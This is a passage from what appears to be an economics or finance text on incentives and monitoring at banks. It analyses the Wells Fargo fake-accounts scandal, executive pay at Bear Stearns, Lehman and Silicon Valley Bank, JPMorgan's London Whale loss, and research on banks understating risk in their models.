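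The bank earned very little directly from the suspect accounts. About 99,000 of the 2.1 million incurred fees, totalling $2.4 million, an average of just over $1 per suspect account. Most of the accounts that customers never paid into earned nothing, and the bank closed them within 90 days.

### Why investors cared about unused accounts

The accounts did more to raise the cross-selling figure, though the outright fakes hardly changed it. When the directors' consultants removed the unfunded accounts and those that customers might not have authorised, the figure fell by at most 0.04 products per household in any quarter. Products that customers had agreed to but didn't use made a much larger difference. The division's leaders recognised in 2015 that up to 10 per cent of the products in the figure, or about 0.6 per household, had gone unused for a year.

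Investors watched the trend, so small changes mattered. In 2013 the figure rose by 0.11, and the bank announced a record. According to the Department of Justice, 0.04 of the increase came from a money-transfer service the bank had added to the calculation without telling investors. The rest came from growth in products that had been inactive for at least a year.

The cross-selling figure also affected some executives' pay. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked a colleague why their boss was preparing a plan that they knew was unattainable. The colleague replied that the figure had left her little choice. The division later developed a version of the figure that counted only active products but never released it, partly because investors might have asked about past sales.

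After the 2016 settlements, three sharp falls in the share price reduced the bank's market value by about $7.8 billion, more than 3,000 times what the suspect accounts had earned in fees. This loss fell on the shareholders whom the strategy was supposed to benefit. Investors were probably reacting to likely penalties and lost customers as well as to the misleading figure.

### Fourteen years of warnings

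In 2002 the bank's investigators discovered that almost an entire Colorado branch had been manipulating sales. In August 2004 a manager in the investigations unit reported that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after revising their sales incentives.

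The chief auditor received the report, but Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that it went any higher. In the year of the report, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and later the whole division, wrote to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

The bank dismissed offenders, eventually about 1,000 a year or 1 per cent of the division's staff, but left the goals unchanged for their replacements. The 1 per cent included only those whom the bank had caught, but Stumpf and Tolstedt took the figure as good news because it seemed to show that the other 99 per cent behaved properly. The dismissals also reassured the internal auditors, who rated the controls "Effective" in 2013 because the bank was finding and removing offenders. When the auditors reviewed the bonus plans in 2012, they relied mainly on the documents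 and did not interview bankers.

Several people who could have reported the cause had reasons not to. The division's heads of risk and human resources both worked for Tolstedt. When Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the company's chief risk officer that the goals were unrealistic, Tolstedt ordered her to stop talking to him. The risk officer could alert the board but could not make the division change its goals. The company's employment lawyers focused on the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was small. Stumpf had championed cross-selling for years and praised Tolstedt as the best banker in America.

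The directors received much less information than the bank had:

| Date | What directors learned about the misconduct | What the bank's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Mentions among other staff misconduct, but not as a major risk | 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011; 1,142 in 2012 |
| May 2015 | 230 dismissals, after an investigation that began in southern California | 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013; 1,293 in 2014 |
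| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011, from the CFPB settlement | The same |

A draft of the May 2015 presentation included the 1 per cent figure. Executives and lawyers deleted it during a conference call, most likely because the division's risk officer argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. None of the participants investigators interviewed remembered the discussion.

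The directors' complaint that executives misled them is therefore well founded, but the *Los Angeles Times* had reported the misconduct in 2013, and the directors accepted vague assurances for more than a year afterwards. In 2018 the Federal Reserve told every serving director that the board had fallen short (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). It also criticised by name two past leaders of the board, Stumpf and Stephen Sanger, who had chaired the directors' own inquiry.

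### Pay, culture or selection

After reading 1,341 case records, the directors' lawyers concluded that sales pressure, rather than bonuses, was the main cause of the misconduct. Employees seldom mentioned bonuses when explaining their actions. They had a motive to blame fear rather than greed, but the bonuses were small enough to make their account plausible. Principal-agent theory still applies to the case, because fear of dismissal is also an incentive.

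A rival explanation is that banking has a dishonest culture or attracts dishonest people, regardless of how employees are paid. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their jobs and others about everyday matters such as watching television. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

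Bankers who had answered the everyday questions reported winning 51.6 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2 per cent, as if they had claimed about one losing toss in six as a win. Employees in other industries showed no such effect. Money cannot explain the difference, because the stakes were the same for both groups of bankers. A tendency for dishonest people to go into banking doesn't explain it either, because bankers reported honestly when they had not been thinking about work. Cohn and his co-authors blamed the industry's culture.

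Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), they reported no significant increase in dishonesty among bankers who had been thinking about their jobs, and suggested that banking culture varies from place to place. Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks with honest staff may be more willing to take part in such a study. The original result may also have been due to chance, since the sample was small.

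At Wells Fargo, misconduct followed the sales goals fairly closely. The share of new accounts that customers paid money into fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. It passed 95 per cent by 2016, after the bank eased the goals and tightened its checks. Neither a culture common to all banks nor a tendency to hire dishonest people easily explains this rise and fall in misconduct. In the years around its peak, the misconduct continued even though at least 30 per cent of the division's staff left every year.

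Local culture mattered, however. The same division set the goals and bonuses everywhere, but California and Arizona, where some managers pushed hardest, had far more suspect accounts per employee than other states.

### What changed

Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016. A new pay plan made base salary a larger share of pay and tied bonuses to customer service and retention. Employees had falsified service scores before, so the bank began emailing customers to confirm new accounts and sending mystery shoppers to branches. It moved 4,100 risk staff from the business divisions to a central department, so the division's risk officer no longer worked for the division's head.

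The board cancelled or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. Stumpf later agreed to a $17.5 million penalty and a ban from the industry, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo leaders face $59 million in fines over scandals*. In 2025 the OCC settled its last three cases against other executives for a total of $150,000, after seeking $18.5 million, as American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports.

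In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. An asset cap gives executives a stronger reason to fix problems than a fine does, because shareholders pay a fine once, while the cost of a cap grows the longer the problems last. Even so, the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and it ended the rest of the order the following March (Federal Reserve, 2026). The chief executive, Charlie Scharf, received $40 million for 2025, partly because the board credited him with getting the bank released from the order.

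## Executive pay at Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Wells Fargo's shareholders lost far more from the fake accounts than the bank earned on them, so the executives who set the sales goals served them badly. The bank failures of 2008 are harder to judge because the executives may have enriched themselves at shareholders' expense, or they may have taken risks that shareholders wanted. Shareholders keep the gains from a risky strategy, while lenders, the deposit insurer or taxpayers bear part of the losses. Paying executives in shares helps align their interests with shareholders', but it can also encourage them to take risks at the expense of these other groups.

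### How a bad gamble can be good for shareholders

The second problem is called risk-shifting. Suppose a bank owes 95 to its depositors and other lenders. A safe plan will leave it with assets of 101 at the end of the year. A gamble will leave it with either 115 or 80, with equal probability.

| Plan | Assets | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 101 | 95 | 6 |
| Gamble succeeds | 115 | 95 | 20 |
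| Gamble fails | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Gamble on average | 97.5 | 87.5 | 10 |

The gamble destroys 3.5 of value on average, but the shareholders gain 4 because the lenders lose 7.5. Limited liability lets the shareholders shift losses to the lenders, and the gamble is tempting because they have little of their own money at stake. If the bank owed only 80, its shareholders would prefer the safe plan, which would leave them with 21, compared with an average of 17.5 under the gamble.

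Other lenders may charge more interest if they foresee the gamble, but insured depositors have no reason to, because the insurer covers the missing 15 if the gamble fails. The insurance resembles a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, because the bank can in effect hand over assets worth 80 to settle debts of 95. That right is worth more when the bank takes more risk, so shareholders profit from risk unless the insurance premium rises with it.

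Shareholders don't always want more risk, though. Clients who trade derivatives with a bank want it to have a high credit rating, so a bank that looks fragile loses business. An executive with most of his wealth in the bank's shares may also be more cautious than shareholders who spread their money across many companies. If all his wealth is in those shares and his satisfaction grows with the square root of his wealth, he will turn down the gamble in the table.

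### What the executives took out before the collapse

The share prices of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two New York investment banks, roughly quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007. In March 2008 Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, held shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak and became worthless. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have driven the banks' risk-taking, because nobody would knowingly gamble away that much of their own money.

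Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that these losses were only the end of the story. They went back to 2000 and added up what each bank's top five executives had already received in cash, leaving out salaries:

| January 2009 dollars, millions | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
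| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Less the value of their holdings in 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

The executives made most of their money from selling shares, not from bonuses. Bear Stearns and Lehman made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, but these long-serving executives could sell a new batch each year. Some of Lehman's options could be exercised much sooner, once the share price had passed set levels. The executives kept all their past bonuses, including those for the "record" results of 2006.

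A hypothetical example shows why early sales matter. Suppose a strategy raises the share price by 25 per cent for several years but has a 40 per cent chance of eventually making the shares worthless. For each $100 of shares at the original price, a shareholder who never sells ends up with $75 on average, while an executive who sells at the higher price gets $125. The executive therefore gains on average from the strategy if he sells more than half his shares before the danger becomes apparent.

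Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that Fuld sold 53 per cent of his shares between 2000 and 2007, measured against the total of those he sold and those he still held in 2008. Three of Cayne's colleagues together sold 83 per cent, but Cayne himself sold only 32 per cent. His net gain over the period was about $28 million of the team's $664 million. The argument about early sales is much stronger for the executives just below Cayne than for Cayne himself, whose losses had featured prominently in the debate.

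The executives' net gains do not prove that risk-taking paid. The gains include ordinary rewards for nine years' work, which the executives would also have received at a more cautious bank, and the executives would have made much more if their banks had survived. Bebchuk and colleagues accept this. They say their figures establish an incentive to take excessive risks, but they do not claim that it changed anyone's decisions. An executive who saw no danger would have behaved the same way under any pay plan, and evidence from two banks chosen because they failed cannot show whether the incentive affected decisions.

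### Chief executives who kept their shares

The managerial incentives hypothesis, as Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call it, holds that pay led executives to take risks at long-term shareholders' expense. If it is right, banks whose chief executives had more at stake alongside shareholders should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this on 95 large American banks and other lenders in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*.

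The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million at the end of 2006, and the typical stake was about eight times a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how much each executive would gain from a 1 per cent rise in the bank's share price. They compared that gain with the bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for its size, its earlier returns and its share price relative to book value.

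Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in the executive's potential gain, which makes it nearly five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The pattern remained after excluding investment banks, so Bear Stearns and Lehman do not explain it. Neither large cash bonuses nor pay that rose with share volatility predicted worse returns after adjusting for other differences between the banks.

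The result depends partly on how one measures the stake. The percentage of a bank that an executive owned was not reliably linked to the bank's share return. However, banks with better-aligned executives did not do better under either measure of the stake.

The executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares from the end of 2006 to the end of 2008, although the median loss was only $5.1 million. More than three quarters reported selling no shares in that period. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price, which American law requires them to disclose, and found none. They conclude that the executives took risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly.

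This is consistent with the figures for Bear Stearns and Lehman, because Fahlenbrach and Stulz started counting close to the peak of the market, while Bebchuk and colleagues started seven years earlier. Cayne could lose $900 million from the peak and still finish slightly ahead of where he was in 2000. The deeper disagreement is over whether share prices reflect a bank's long-term prospects. If they do, an executive can't profit by raising short-term results in ways that lead to a later disaster, because buyers will pay less for his shares. In the invented example, the executive gains only because buyers pay $125 for shares worth $75.

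Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence counts against the idea that executives had too little in common with shareholders, but it does not rule out risk-shifting. A study of returns during a crisis covers only gambles that failed, and in the example at the start, a failed gamble leaves shareholders with nothing while the cautious bank's shareholders still have 6. Banks whose executives held large stakes should have done worse in 2008 whether those executives were gambling in their shareholders' interest or had honestly misjudged the risk. The executives' failure to sell makes it unlikely that they expected a collapse, but they may have knowingly accepted a small chance of one.

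The stakes were also not assigned at random. A chief executive's shares are worth more if the bank has recently done well, and it may have done well by taking the risks that later hurt it. The study controls for returns in 2006, but not for everything a bank did in earlier years.

### High pay as a result of risk

A third explanation reverses cause and effect. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman argue in *Yesterday's Heroes* (2015) that risky firms have to pay more because their managers bear more risk. A manager who owns 1 per cent of a volatile firm has a more uncertain income than one who owns 1 per cent of a stable firm, and will want compensation for that.

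In the standard model of pay, a risky firm would reduce the bonus rate instead. Cheng and colleagues explain why it might not by letting effort be worth more at some firms than at others. If each unit of effort produces h units of output, the best bonus rate becomes

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²/h²)

With r = 2, c = 1, σ² = 0.5 and h = 1, the rate is 0.5, as before. The manager's average pay must exceed what he could get elsewhere by 0.125 for his effort and 0.125 for the risk. If σ² and h² both double, the best rate is still 0.5, but the manager works harder and bears more risk, so the firm has to pay him 0.25 for each. His extra pay doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, although he has done nothing to make the firm riskier.

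Cheng and colleagues studied American financial firms from 1992 to 2008. They compared what each firm paid its top five executives with what firms of similar size in the same line of business paid, and sorted the firms into five groups, from 1 for the lowest relative pay to 5 for the highest. On average, Bear Stearns and the mortgage lender Countrywide ranked 4.9, the insurer AIG 4.4, Lehman 4.3 and JPMorgan 2.2.

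Because current pay might affect current risk, they used earlier measures of risk, in some tests from as far back as the year the firm's shares were first listed. One measure was beta, which is how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Beta can identify firms that in effect sell insurance against a crash, as Foster and Young's unskilled manager does. Firms whose earlier beta was one standard deviation higher paid their executives 0.27 standard deviations more. The percentage of the firm that executives owned hardly varied with risk, as the theory requires.

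Pay had no link with standard measures of weak shareholder rights, and pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions owned more of the risky, high-paying firms. This is evidence against the idea that powerful managers simply overpaid themselves, since high pay should then have gone with weak shareholder rights and few professional investors. According to *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, an article from Tuck, the Dartmouth business school where Cheng then taught, he sees the executives as doing what their shareholders wanted. If so, giving shareholders more power over pay would not have made the banks safer.

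Measuring risk earlier rules out this year's bonus as its cause, but a lasting bonus culture could still have made a firm both risky and generous from the beginning. The theory also assumes that managers cannot change their firm's risk, while the dispute about 2008 is over whether they did. The evidence on institutional owners is more informative, though investors can own shares in a risky bank without having asked for the risk.

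Most studies of the crisis looked only at the highest-paid executives, who do not place the trades. *Incentive pay and bank risk-taking* (Efing, Hau and colleagues, 2015) used payroll records from 67 Austrian, German and Swiss banks to measure bonuses in the departments that trade and deal in securities. Trading income was higher and more volatile where bonuses made up a larger share of pay, especially between 2003 and 2007, when bonuses were largest.

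Successful trading raises bonuses, so this link could run in either direction. Efing and colleagues therefore predicted each trading department's bonuses from those in unrelated parts of the same bank, such as retail branches, where a good year for traders should not directly change the bonus formula. The link with trading income remained. But a bank that pays large bonuses everywhere may also hire bolder people or tolerate more risk, so this method is less convincing than random assignment. The study also measured swings in trading income, not losses to lenders.

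None of these studies finds that shareholders and executives generally wanted different things before 2008. The case for a conflict is strongest at firms where executives sold most of their shares early. Bear Stearns's lenders lost nothing, partly because the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to support its sale, whereas Lehman's lenders lost heavily. Lenders who expect to be rescued have little reason to charge a riskier bank more, so they do little to restrain its risk-taking.

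### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that finance them. Its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds backed by the American government. These carried almost no risk of default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises to 4 per cent.

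Silicon Valley Bank did not have to deduct losses from its profits when bonds that it intended to hold to maturity fell in value. The higher interest on long-term bonds therefore raised its annual earnings, while a fall in the bonds' value did not reduce them. By the end of 2022, the losses it had not deducted came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023. It found that senior managers' pay through 2022 depended on short-term earnings and return on equity and included no measures of risk. The managers therefore had a financial reason to put short-term profit ahead of sound risk management.

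Some of their decisions fit that description. As interest rates began to rise, the bank removed hedges that would have paid out if rates rose further, because it was more concerned about the effect of falling rates on its income. In April 2022 its model showed that it had exceeded its limit for interest-rate risk. Managers responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which improved the model's result without changing the bonds. The European loan officers had similarly altered a customer's debts until the application passed.

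On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money. The government then protected all deposits, including the uninsured ones.

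Barr's review focused mainly on other causes. The directors did not hold managers to account, and the bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Supervisors were slow to recognise the problems and to insist that the bank fix them, even though it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The review also blamed the looser rules the Federal Reserve adopted for banks of this size after a 2018 law, and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive. The run was exceptionally fast because the bank's customers were a concentrated group who shared their fears on social media and could withdraw money by phone.

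Silicon Valley Bank's pay plan rewarded what its managers did, which gives some support to those who blame incentives for the failures of 2008. But the review did not compare the bank with surviving banks that paid executives the same way, and managers who wrongly expected rates to fall would also have dropped the hedges. The evidence of risk-shifting is more specific. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sued former executives and directors in January 2025, it alleged that the bank, while already in distress, had paid its parent company a $294 million dividend in late 2022. Such a payment moves money out of the reach of depositors and their insurer.

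### Paying executives partly in debt

If owning shares leads an executive to favor shareholders over lenders, a bank can also give him a stake in its debts. Jensen and Meckling pointed out in 1976 that a manager who holds the same fraction of a firm's debt as of its shares gains nothing by shifting value between lenders and shareholders. Bebchuk and Spamann later proposed tying bankers' pay to a basket of the bank's securities, including bonds, rather than to its shares alone.

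Suppose the figures in the opening example are in billions of dollars, and the chief executive owns 0.4 per cent of the shares, the median in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. His shares are worth $24 million under the safe plan and an average of $40 million under the gamble, so the gamble gains him $16 million on average. It costs lenders an average of 7.9 per cent of what the bank owes them. If he judges only by averages, he would need to hold about $203 million of the bank's ordinary debt before his loss as a lender cancelled his gain as a shareholder.

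Few banks would pay an executive that much. A cheaper alternative is deferred pay that he loses completely if the bank fails. Since the gamble fails half the time, $32 million of deferred pay is enough to cancel his gain. Too much deferred pay would make him turn down good risks too. For example, a different gamble that leaves assets of 125 or 85 with equal chance is worth 4 more on average than the safe plan, but he would refuse it if he had more than $72 million of deferred pay to lose.

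The economists Alex Edmans and Qi Liu have argued that ordinary debt gives an executive a reason to limit the damage when a bank fails, which he lacks if any failure wipes out his deferred pay. If he holds ordinary debt, he recovers 84 cents on the dollar when the bank's assets are worth 80 but only 53 cents when they are worth 50.

Many executives already hold something similar, because company pensions and deferred salary are often unsecured claims on the firm. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that American banks whose chief executives held more of these claims relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default during the crisis. The study cannot show that the claims made executives cautious, because executives who were already cautious may have let their deferred pay build up.

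The proposal also works only if the debt can lose value. At Silicon Valley Bank, a claim tied to the deposits would have paid in full because the government protected every depositor, while one tied to the parent company's bonds would have lost heavily. Even a claim tied to the bonds would have done little to change the managers' behavior if they believed that interest rates were about to fall.

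## Risk monitoring and the London Whale loss at JPMorgan

In 2012, a unit of JPMorgan, the largest American bank, got back within a risk limit by replacing a whole model, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's managers did so in 2022 by changing an assumption in one. JPMorgan went on to lose about $6.2 billion on the unit's trades. It still earned a record $21.3 billion that year, but the loss is instructive because so many people had the job of preventing it. The bank had risk officers, model reviewers and a group that checked traders' prices, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) kept about 65 examiners on its premises.

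Most of what follows comes from two investigations. A task force of the bank's own managers reported in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March. The task force was hardly independent. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) points out that the task force described its views on Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The two reports agree on most of the events and differ mainly over who was to blame.

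### A hedge that changed sides

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe bonds. From about 2006 it also traded credit derivatives. In the basic contract, a buyer of protection pays a regular premium to a seller, who compensates the buyer if a company defaults. Other versions cover an index of many companies. At first, the office's London team mainly bought protection. The stated purpose was to hedge the bank's loans, since the portfolio would gain in a recession, when those loans lost money.

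In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital regulators require. Closing positions would have done this, but the traders estimated that closing about a third of the portfolio would cost slightly more than $500 million. Instead, they sold protection on some indices to offset what they had bought on others. In three months the portfolio's net face value rose from $51 billion to $157 billion. By then the team had sold so much protection that a downturn would hurt the portfolio rather than help it. The portfolio was also so large that the team could not trade it without moving prices against themselves.

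The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the office, ordered the traders to stop trading. Two weeks later the press reported that Bruno Iksil, a trader nicknamed the London Whale, was distorting the market, and on 13 April Dimon dismissed the story as a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank announced a further loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. According to a 2013 SEC order, the bank's quarterly report, published the same day, stated that its disclosure controls were effective.

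### The limits

JPMorgan measured risk with value at risk (VaR), a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed on 95 days in 100. In mid-January the office's VaR exceeded its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including Dimon, approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month a new model took effect, and the office's VaR for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were the same.

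An analyst in the office began work on the new model in 2011 because he and the traders thought the old one overstated their risk. But he worked for the people subject to the risk limit, and they pressed the bank's reviewers to approve the model quickly. It ran on spreadsheets into which someone had to copy data by hand, and one contained a faulty formula that lowered the result, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), which draws on the task force's report. The analyst had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

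Even a correct VaR at the 95 per cent level does not measure how large losses could be on the other five days in 100. Suppose a trader sells insurance that has a one in 100 chance each day of costing $500 million. His VaR is zero, and he has a better than even chance of getting through a quarter without a loss.

Banks therefore use other limits, and the office broke those too. One capped the portfolio's sensitivity to changes in the price of protection. By April the portfolio exceeded that cap by more than 1,000 per cent, and the office's managers argued that the measure was out of date. In late February, an estimate from another model showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and the office's head of market risk wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was very close to the final loss, though partly by luck, since it was for an outcome with a one in 1,000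 chance.

The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels between January and April. Managers usually responded by allowing an exception or disputing the measure. They had good arguments against some of the measures, but while they argued, the traders kept adding to the position.

### Prices and the supervisor

These derivatives did not trade on an exchange, so the traders estimated the value of their own positions each day. Dealers quote a buying price and a higher selling price, and the team had normally used the midpoint. From late January it chose prices nearer whichever end made the loss smaller. Accounting rules allow some judgement within the range, so the team could defend almost any single price, but small differences added up on positions this large. A junior trader, Julien Grout, recorded the gap between his prices and the midpoints for several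 days in March, and by the 16th it had reached $432 million.

The small valuation control group checked prices only at the end of each month and accepted any that fell within set tolerances. A special internal review later put the gap at the end of March at $512 million but still concluded that the prices complied with accounting rules. Parties to a derivative hand over collateral according to its current value, and the banks that had traded with the office disputed its valuations by as much as $690 million in total. JPMorgan's own investment bank valued the same contracts closer to the midpoint. In July, after listening to recordings of the traders' calls, JPMorgan decided it could not trust their prices and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

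The OCC relied on what the bank sent. Early in 2012 the regular reports stopped including the office's results, and the examiners did not ask why. Other reports did list the breached limits. In January the bank told the OCC that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44 per cent, and the OCC did not question this. When the press stories appeared in April, the examiners accepted the bank's assurance that the portfolio was a hedge. Achilles Macris, who supervised the London team, was later fined £792,900 by the British regulator for not being open with the regulator about the portfolio's troubles.

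### Pay and blame

Drew earned about $14 million for 2011 and Iksil nearly $7 million. Their bonuses were discretionary, so no formula linked them to the portfolio's profit. The task force did not think the pay system had unduly encouraged the trades, but the Senate investigators thought the traders' pay history showed that the bank rewarded gains more than good risk management. One such gain came a few months earlier, when the portfolio made about $400 million after American Airlines went bankrupt.

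A true hedge loses money in most years, as fire insurance does, so a bank that judges its hedgers by profit gives them a reason to do something other than hedge. The London team had this incentive whatever the exact terms of its bonuses. But the trades of early 2012 look more like an attempt to avoid admitting a $500 million loss than a gamble for a bonus, and the traders might have done the same on flat salaries to protect their jobs or reputations.

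The bank dismissed or replaced the managers responsible and took back as much of their pay as its rules allowed, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The board cut Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million. Regulators in the United States and Britain fined the bank about $920 million in September 2013.

Who decided on the prices remains in dispute. American prosecutors charged Grout and his superior, Javier Martin-Artajo, with hiding losses, but dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony. Iksil maintains that senior managers knew of the strategy and directed it. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed poor judgement and execution in the office, and poor escalation of problems to senior managers. It also conceded that scrutiny had not kept up with changes in the portfolio.

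### Understated risk at other banks

Regulators let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. This capital is a multiple of the reported VaR, starting at three. If losses exceed the reported VaR too often, the multiple rises, reaching a maximum of four after ten such "exceptions" in a year.

Even with the maximum penalty, a bank can need less capital if it understates its VaR than if it reports it accurately. Suppose its true one-day VaR is $100 million. Scaled up to ten days, as the rules require, this is $316 million, and the bank needs three times that in capital, or $949 million. If it reports $70 million, it needs only $664 million. The understatement would probably cause about 13 exceptions in the following year, but even at the maximum multiple of four, the bank would need only $885 million. It loses by understating only if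 the supervisor makes it fix the model or punishes it in some other way.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. These banks reported VaR at the 99 per cent level, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average was 0.54, which looks excellent until one divides it by period:

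| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

A supervisor who checked the models in 2006 would have found them cautious. In calm years, losses rarely reach the risk figure a bank reports, so a supervisor can't easily tell from the losses whether the bank is understating its risk.

Even models built in good faith would have underestimated losses in the financial crisis, so Begley and colleagues tested whether exceptions were more common at banks that had more to gain from a low VaR. A bank short of equity finds it expensive to raise more, so it gains most from a lower capital requirement. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for the bank's usual record and for conditions common to all banks that quarter. Taking more risk would not explain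 this, because an accurate model would produce a higher VaR and exceptions would stay at one day in 100.

Being unusually unprepared for the crisis could still explain why a bank both lost equity and had a failing model. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five exceptions in a year comes under closer scrutiny, and it then has less to lose from another exception. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just short of it. The comparison is suggestive, but a bank with five exceptions may just be in the middle of a turbulent year. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova identify a likely method of understating risk. Reported risk varies with permitted choices, such as how much past data a model uses, and banks with little equity choose less conservative options.

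The same thing happened with ordinary loans. From 2007, the international Basel II rules let a bank use its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default to set its capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the models first, one loan portfolio at a time. A German firm might therefore borrow from two banks that both estimated its probability of default, when only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement.

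Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared estimates of default risk made for the same firm in the same year, using loans from the 45 German banks that adopted the new system. Estimates used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that were not (0.71 to 0.78 per cent rather than 1 per cent, for example). Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

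The banks seem to have known that they were understating the risk of some loans, because they charged higher interest on them. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change when their loans moved to the new system, and the gap was widest for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. The European loan officers altered figures, but a lender could produce the same pattern just by favouring borrowers whose risk the model understated.

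Understatement seemed smaller for the few firms that also had a rating from an outside agency. That fits what happened at JPMorgan, where other banks' valuations of the same contracts were harder to dismiss than JPMorgan's own risk limits.

### Monitors as agents

An investor who hires a monitor to watch a manager has two agents whose effort she cannot see, which Gryglewicz and Mayer (2018), in *Delegated Monitoring and Contracting*, call a double agency problem. In their model, she gives the manager stronger performance pay than she would if she could trust the monitor. This increases the effect of monitoring on results, and therefore on the monitor's own pay. The manager in the model chooses only how hard to work, but a manager at a trading desk also chooses how much risk to take, so stronger performance pay there could make a lax monitor more dangerous.

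JPMorgan's monitors had ordinary reasons to go along with the traders. The task force found that some of the office's risk staff saw the office's managers as their bosses, rather than the bank's central risk department. The office's risk committee met only three times in 2011. A risk officer who forced the team to sell would have caused an immediate, certain loss to prevent a larger one that might never have come. Even monitors who report faithfully may lack the power to act, like the internal investigators at Wells Fargo who blamed the sales goals in 2004.

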